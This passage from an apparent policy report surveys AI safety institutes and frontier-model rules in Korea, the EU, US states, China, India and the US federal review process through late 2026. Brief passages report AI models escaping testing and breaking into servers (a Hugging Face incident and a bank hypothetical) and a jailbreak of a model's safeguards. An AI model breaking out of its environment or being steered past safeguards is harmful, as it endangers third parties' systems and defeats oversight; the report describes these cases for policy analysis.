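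A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

The act also gives the Korean AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which neither the British nor the American institute had when it was founded. The institute analyses risks, develops evaluation methods and works with foreign institutes. It provides expertise to the ministry, which issues the orders, but does not enforce the act itself, so its researchers can still work with developers on friendly terms.

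The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, for offences such as ignoring a corrective order or failing to appoint a representative. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine tens of thousands of times larger. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could not come before late January 2027. The order to stop is the act's only serious threat to a leading American developer, and using it would deprive Korean customers of the product.

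### British proposals and American state laws

Britain has discussed similar powers without adopting them. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill. A separate bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create an AI regulator, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

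California and New York have an advantage because many developers are within their jurisdiction. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some of what the EU may have missed. It also counts later rounds of training towards its computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Zhang reports that an Illinois law goes further by naming development itself as a trigger for regulation.

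| Law | Computing threshold | What authorities can obtain | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Documents, answers to questions and access to the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | Documents, risk assessments and inspections of premises | 30 million won |
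| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with the main duties limited to companies with revenue above $500 million | Incident reports, within 15 days in most cases, and summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with the same revenue limit | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither American state gave its officials the right to test models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the future of these laws depends partly on the federal government.

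### Can a market lead without the developers?

The EU hosts Mistral AI but none of the companies with the strongest models. It has still persuaded most of the leading American developers to accept detailed commitments on testing, and can now check whether they keep them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety and security chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI around the world. This is plausible, because a company that has written a framework and a model report for Brussels can reuse most of the work elsewhere. California's law requires a similar framework, but the chapter and the law both drew on what the companies already did, so the similarity is only weak evidence that California followed the EU.

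Supporters of legal powers also argue that the AI Office can put awkward questions to every developer because its authority does not depend on good relations with them. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

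Staffing is the easiest objection to meet, since the EU can hire people and pay outside experts. But a team of fewer than 40 has to read reports from every leading developer and judge tests that the developers designed. If the team cannot find the errors in those reports and tests, the EU will decide most cases on the companies' own assessments.

Others object that strict rules will make developers release products later in Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could interpret images, and Apple delayed some of its AI features there. But Meta objected mainly to data protection rules and Apple to competition law, so neither case shows what the AI Act will do. The act doesn't require approval before launch, and a company acting in good faith can deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late. The assessment takes time, but a careful developer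 would do much of it anyway.

American pressure is harder to deal with. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Any large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response, and the EU has exports to lose. South Korea is even more exposed because it has a smaller market and relies on the United States for its defence. A large market gives its government influence over developers, but the country that hosts them can respond with measures unrelated to AI.

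Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years. The six months end in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open the two cases.

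## China, India and other countries outside the Network, 2025 to 2026

The Network's ten members do not include China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, or India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit. Each country announced an AI institute in early 2025 and built it from existing universities and research bodies. China has since founded its own international AI organisation and agreed with the United States on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

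### China's association and its members

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. On its website it describes its job as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions" abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association and draws on dozens of interviews. The association is a coalition whose members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Two other members, the China Academy of Information and Communications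 Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry. CCID has done little on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development interests.

Several groups wanted to become China's national AI safety institute. Rival organisations appeared in Shanghai and Beijing from July 2024, and some claimed the title on their websites. In October, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* found no official institute, only government-linked bodies doing similar work. A coalition meant the government did not have to choose between the groups, though DigiChina noted that it left out two of the newest, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

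The association's relation to the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and its main public champion, wrote that it had government support but did not say from which department. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In mid-2025 they could find no sign that the association had its own budget, staff or research teams. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

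The name also varies with the audience. The usual English version puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese version reverses the order. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2025), which helped to organise the launch, also put "development" first in its English version.

At the launch, the association presented a six-point proposal. It wanted the United Nations to be the central forum on AI risks, with national institutes sharing good practice alongside it. It also called for scientific agreement on "red lines", for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for ways to curb the spread of dangerous models. The proposal went further than the statement governments agreed on in Paris the same day, which did not mention loss of control.

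Fu was less worried about open-weight models, which Bengio has warned could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. This argument suits China's interests, since its leading developers publish their weights, but many Western researchers make it too.

### Is it an institute like the others?

Singer and colleagues think the association differs from the British and American institutes because it shows few signs of testing models or doing any other domestic work. DigiChina points out that several organisations in the coalition already do most of the work described in the Network's mission statement, including evaluations, research and standards. Both are right, and they disagree about whether to count the members' work as the association's.

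Some members test for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous chemical. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. The most substantial example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework of July 2025, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models against the framework, some crossed yellow lines but none crossed a red one.

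Canada, France and India, like China, spread the work of their institutes over existing bodies. In China's case, however, there is no evidence that anyone can give the member bodies instructions. If a foreign institute shared a confidential test with the Chinese association, it is unclear who would be responsible for protecting it.

### What Chinese developers have to test

China has required a form of pre-release testing since August 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must assess it and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Singer and colleagues, the assessments are primarily about politically sensitive content.

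China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to carry out security assessments in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, published in February 2024. Its main numerical requirements are unusually exact.

| What the company checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Training data as a whole | At least 96% acceptable in a sample of 4,000 items checked by people |
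| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, covering 31 listed risks |
| Answers to test questions | At least 90% acceptable in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a test of 1,000 and still pass. The last row stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything difficult. The questions the model must answer include some on China's political system and history. The 31 risks include discrimination, privacy breaches and intellectual property infringement as well as threats to state power. The document mentions self-replication and help with biological weapons only as long-term concerns, and has no test for them. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

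No Western government in the Network has numerical pass marks of this kind for general-purpose models. But a model that can take over a simulated corporate network could still meet all of these marks. The rules cover services for the Chinese public, so they largely do not apply to a developer that publishes weights for foreigners to download.

Chinese guidance on the most severe risks is voluntary. The second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which officials released in September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons, and suggests grading AI systems by risk. Chinese companies have also made promises. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and two more developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed them in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry released a domestic version, which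 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

China's leaders may want more. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues took this as a hint of future regulation, but judged that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth.

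### The organisation in Shanghai

China has put more public effort into international forums than into its association. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the conference published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Fudan University. Most of the plan's 13 points are about sharing the benefits of AI through computing infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. One, on safety, recommends testing systems for risk, managing them by risk level and sharing information about threats.

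The Next Web reported that for a year no country formally announced that it would join the organisation. Twenty-nine countries then signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, although it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

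According to the breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founders are China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 other Asian countries. The Asian founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and the African founders include Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of the countries named here belongs to the Network. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies, so the founders are not all governments hostile to the United States.

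The organisation has a founding agreement, a headquarters city and 29 signatories, but the ministry's announcement mentions no secretary-general, budget or programme of work. It also does not say when the agreement takes effect, which for most treaties happens only after enough signatories have ratified them. The organisation's stated purpose, to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", could cover almost any work on AI, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it will test models.

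The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the Shanghai organisation's signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency (2026). The organisation started with ten African members, while the Network has only one, Kenya. A government with no frontier developers and no testers may value an invitation to join a body as a founder more than access to guidance on running benchmarks. Its broad membership gives China a claim to speak for many countries, but no other founder hosts a leading developer, so the organisation adds little to what China could already do about frontier models.

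### The American-Chinese talks

The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Chinese state media and commentators later gave a different reason for the talks, Asia Times (2026) reported. They said Washington wanted them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the founding of the Shanghai organisation. The dates do not fit this account well, because the leaders had agreed to a dialogue two months before anyone signed the Shanghai agreement.

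On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. This probably helped, since neither side was likely to give way on chips.

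In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Yet by the end of the week he had agreed to both a dialogue and a channel. The most likely explanation is that he objects to rules that many countries write together, but not to an arrangement with one rival that leaves American companies free to do as they like.

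The U.S. and Chinese governments each published a list of results, and the two lists match closely on AI except for its name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI".

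The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then the American side was describing a larger agenda than the Chinese side was. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The day after the meeting he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

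In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. The account includes no reply from Trump on AI and no agreement about military uses.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September, next session by November | Agreed in September, next session in November |
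| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the September list or the Shenzhen account |
| Human part in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen account |
| Coordination against safety risks, with AI always under human control | Bessent hoped to exchange practices on human control | Xi called for it in September and November |

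Only the first two rows are joint commitments. The agreement on military AI may well be real, since it is close to what Xi said in general terms, but it is hard to hold one side to an agreement that the other announced in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

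After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also spoke of guardrails, which BigGo Finance (2026) reported as an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but he gave no details. At the meeting, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the most practical result so far. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and it breaks out and gets into a Chinese bank's servers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened and help the bank shut the model out.

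Neither government has said whether such a case would count. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements do not set a threshold for an incident, name the officials who would staff the channel or explain what happens after an alert. Each government can also report only the accidents it knows about, and the United States has no general law requiring developers to report them to the government. American officials might therefore learn of one from a company's blog post, as EU officials did in July. Each side would also have to believe the other's explanation, and an attacker could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident.

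Analysts were cautiously positive in September. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts might make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone could (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). It is too early to tell whether they will. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session separately from the leaders' meeting, and three days before that meeting the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

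### India's institute and the Delhi summit

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It follows what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model. The hub, in the electronics and information technology ministry's IndiaAI Mission, chooses the research subjects and pays for the work. The spokes, which are universities and other partners, do the research.

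The projects show that the government wants India's institute to work on problems Indians already have, in a country with many languages and several hundred million people using the internet on their phones. The Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras are working on a system for detecting deepfakes, and the one in Kharagpur is working on detecting faked voices. Other projects cover bias in AI for farming and tools for security testing. Singer and colleagues observed that when India and France announced their institutes, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control.

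India's institute studies bias and misleading content, which British ministers took out of their own institute's remit. It pays less attention to testing models for hacking and weapons risks, the main focus of the British and American institutes. Its structure makes it easy to start work on a new subject, because the researchers and laboratories already exist. It is less suited to testing an unreleased model in a few weeks, which requires a permanent team with secure computers and the developer's trust.

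More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. Agreement was easier because the text is voluntary and mostly about access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. On safety, they welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can choose to use. The declaration sets no risk thresholds and does not require testing.

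Several leading developers also made voluntary promises in Delhi to publish aggregated information on how people use AI and to improve their tests in languages other than English. The second promise is useful for safety because safeguards can be much weaker in other languages, as the Network found with Japanese.

Before the summit, UK AISI wrote that the Network planned to meet there to compare lessons and agree priorities for the year. India therefore hosted a meeting of the Network, although its own institute was not a member.

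### Should the Network admit them?

The argument for admitting India is that it could easily show what it would contribute, as CSIS suggested in 2024 that applicants should do. The Network relied on Canadian staff to grade Telugu in its multilingual exercise. India has tens of millions of native Telugu speakers, and researchers who work in many other languages that the Network has never tested. It also has an institute, which Australia and Kenya did not have when they joined.

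India's main weakness as a potential member is that its institute has little to offer on dangerous capabilities. But the same is true of some current members, and the Network's shared work has been on methods rather than secret tests. It is hard to see a good technical reason for leaving India out, though India may not want to join a group formed around American allies.

China is a much harder case, but there is more to gain. British testers estimate that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Nobody can recall published weights, so testers need to find dangerous abilities before publication. Foreign institutes can rarely do that. The British and Americans could test Kimi K3 before its weights were published only because the model was already online. Chinese testers with the developer's cooperation, or the regulator's authority,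 could start much earlier.

American policymakers worry that technical cooperation on testing would inadvertently improve China's dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Testers who check whether a model can help build a weapon have to work out which questions matter and how to draw out the best answers, and that knowledge is useful to someone who wants to build one. Private test questions could also leak to developers.

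Of the organisations involved, BAAI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, and part of CCID works with the military industry. An American tester who sent software to the association might therefore break the law. Politics would probably rule it out anyway. The American center's mandate includes assessing adversaries' models, and Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" the day after he returned from Shenzhen. Other members might hesitate to share findings about unreleased American models with the association present, and American developers could stop supplying those models.

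These objections are good reasons to refuse full membership, but they give little reason to avoid joint work on public benchmarks and models. If BAAI had also run the Network's pilot test, the Americans might have learned whether a Chinese laboratory's scores are comparable with their own. That matters because the American center and DeepSeek have published very different estimates of how far one of DeepSeek's models trails the American frontier.

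Narrower exchanges have already taken place. Singapore, a founding member of the Network, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. Chinese scientists advised on Bengio's first international report. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings. Bessent expects an exchange of pre-release testing practices, which would go further because governments would take part, but China has not publicly agreed to it.

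Singer and colleagues favour a looser approach, in which each country adapts ideas from abroad for its own reasons. They point to the safety commitments of the 17 Chinese companies, which followed the Seoul commitments without any treaty. They think this approach may last longer than a formal framework that has to reconcile rival governments. It also avoids most of the security objections, because nobody has to share tests. However, outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep their promises. Foreign institutes can test models whose weights the companies publish, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

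## 2026: American security review and the dispute over British access

The United States had had a formal review process for only three months when Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of exchanging pre-release testing practices with China. Until that spring, the American center had handled such testing through voluntary agreements with developers. The new process is mostly secret and measures only hacking ability, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has the deciding role. Because of a related White House request, the British institute lost access to some of the newest American models for several weeks.

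### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), the company had at first thought the model too dangerous to release. Two results reported in LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* show why. Mozilla found that the model had discovered more than 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and the British institute found that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what such a model could do to the financial system.

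The US government wanted both to use the model and to guard against it. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company. By late April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass that decision, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reported that the NSA was already using Mythos.

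Officials considered several kinds of review. In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. A broader plan would have given the government a formal role in vetting every new model before it went on the market. The cyber director's office later briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on an order that would let intelligence agencies review models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

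The American center was expanding its testing at the same time. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). For a few weeks it seemed that the center might run the new reviews itself.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

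President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about protecting government networks and other important systems from attack, but Section 3 covers the review of frontier models. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to set up the review process. They had to consult the Commerce Department (through NIST), but the order does not mention the American center. NSA specialists had helped the center test o1 in 2024, but under the order the NSA would make the decisions, with NIST as an adviser.

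The process has four parts:

1. **Benchmark.** Officials develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is working on exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
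3. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose which organisations will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to release a model to its partners on 1 July and to the public on 1 August, the government's access could start on 1 June. The order sets no minimum or maximum gap between the two releases.

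Developers do not have to take part. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the provision does not stop the government from using its powers under other laws.

Biden's revoked order was compulsory, used a published threshold, and covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. Under Trump's order, a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered, though the American center might still test it under its own agreements. Because the threshold is secret, developers cannot train a model to score just below it and attackers learn nothing from it. But a company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have set the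 threshold sensibly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would give hackers a new target. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The agencies reviewing the models would therefore also use them.

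### Export controls and lists of approved users

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the US government applied compulsory export controls to both, barring access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

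Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the cutoff to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, the government cut off a model used around the world over an ability that was already widely available. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

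Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The American center tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that surpassed existing ones in areas relevant to national security. It also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

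OpenAI came under similar pressure without an export order. In late June the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, because officials and the company both thought the model was about as capable as Mythos. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

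By July the arrangement seemed to have become routine. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the two companies' most powerful models, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. A White House official denied CNBC's report in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

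Both accounts may be accurate. No published rule required a company to submit its list of partners, and under Executive Order 14409 the government offers only to "collaborate" on choosing them. But both companies had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its best models three days after launch, so they may well have treated a request as an instruction.

The approvals also affected other countries. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Mythos 5 became available again at the end of June, only American organisations could use it at first, and Anthropic was still asking the government to restore foreign partners' access.

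### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, about when it was due. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House met developers the next day to discuss the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start.

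It emerged from the meeting that officials planned to review only closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not models whose developers publish the weights. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with the discussions, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) gives the same account. The order itself does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models.

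Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds. An early review matters more for them because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, also develop open models that the review would miss.

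Mingyan Liu criticised the design of the process in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, but they all belong to the same administration. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a bank or hospital that is turned down cannot tell why.

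Liu proposes keeping the benchmark secret but having government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have the necessary clearances and do not take money from the developers they would judge. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and security agencies would still make the final decisions. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The checks would make errors less likely, though the public would still have to trust people it could not question.

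### The American center in 2026

The center lost two directors in the year that its subject became a White House priority. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

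The center also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems performed. In August, weeks after the center and the British institute had published their joint findings on Kimi K3, members of Congress began asking why. The center is still taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, but that guidance explains how to test models and does not provide the results that the missing reports would have contained.

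The center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is the same as the maximum Congress allowed in 2024, although the center now has agreements with five developers, up from two that year. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more funding and support.

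Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that politics will influence findings on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials will soften or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

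The center has always belonged to a department run by a political appointee, so it was never strictly independent. The British institute also sits in a ministry. The center's best protection was publishing its methods and scores, which let anyone check whether a conclusion went further than the evidence, as critics did with its DeepSeek reports. A change in reporting lines matters more without publication and without a permanent director to resist pressure.

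The case for closeness may prove right, but little evidence supported it by November. The center's budget had not grown, and the order had already given the most important new task to the NSA. The center might still influence decisions in ways outsiders could not detect, for example by privately telling White House staff that a reported weakness is minor, as it apparently did with Fable 5's safeguards.

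### How the British lost and regained access

The British institute kept its access to American models through the summer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, although the American government had approved the model only for selected American organisations. The institute's staff were used to broad access. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it gave government testers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led to changes in its defences.

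Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). It did not give the model to the British institute beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026)). The Financial Times reported that the decision caused private concern in the British government.

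On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that Washington had applied the same policy to each new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

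The table shows what is known about the institute's access to models released around that time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the three models released on 22 September.

| Model | Release in 2026 | British access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected American organisations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
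| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
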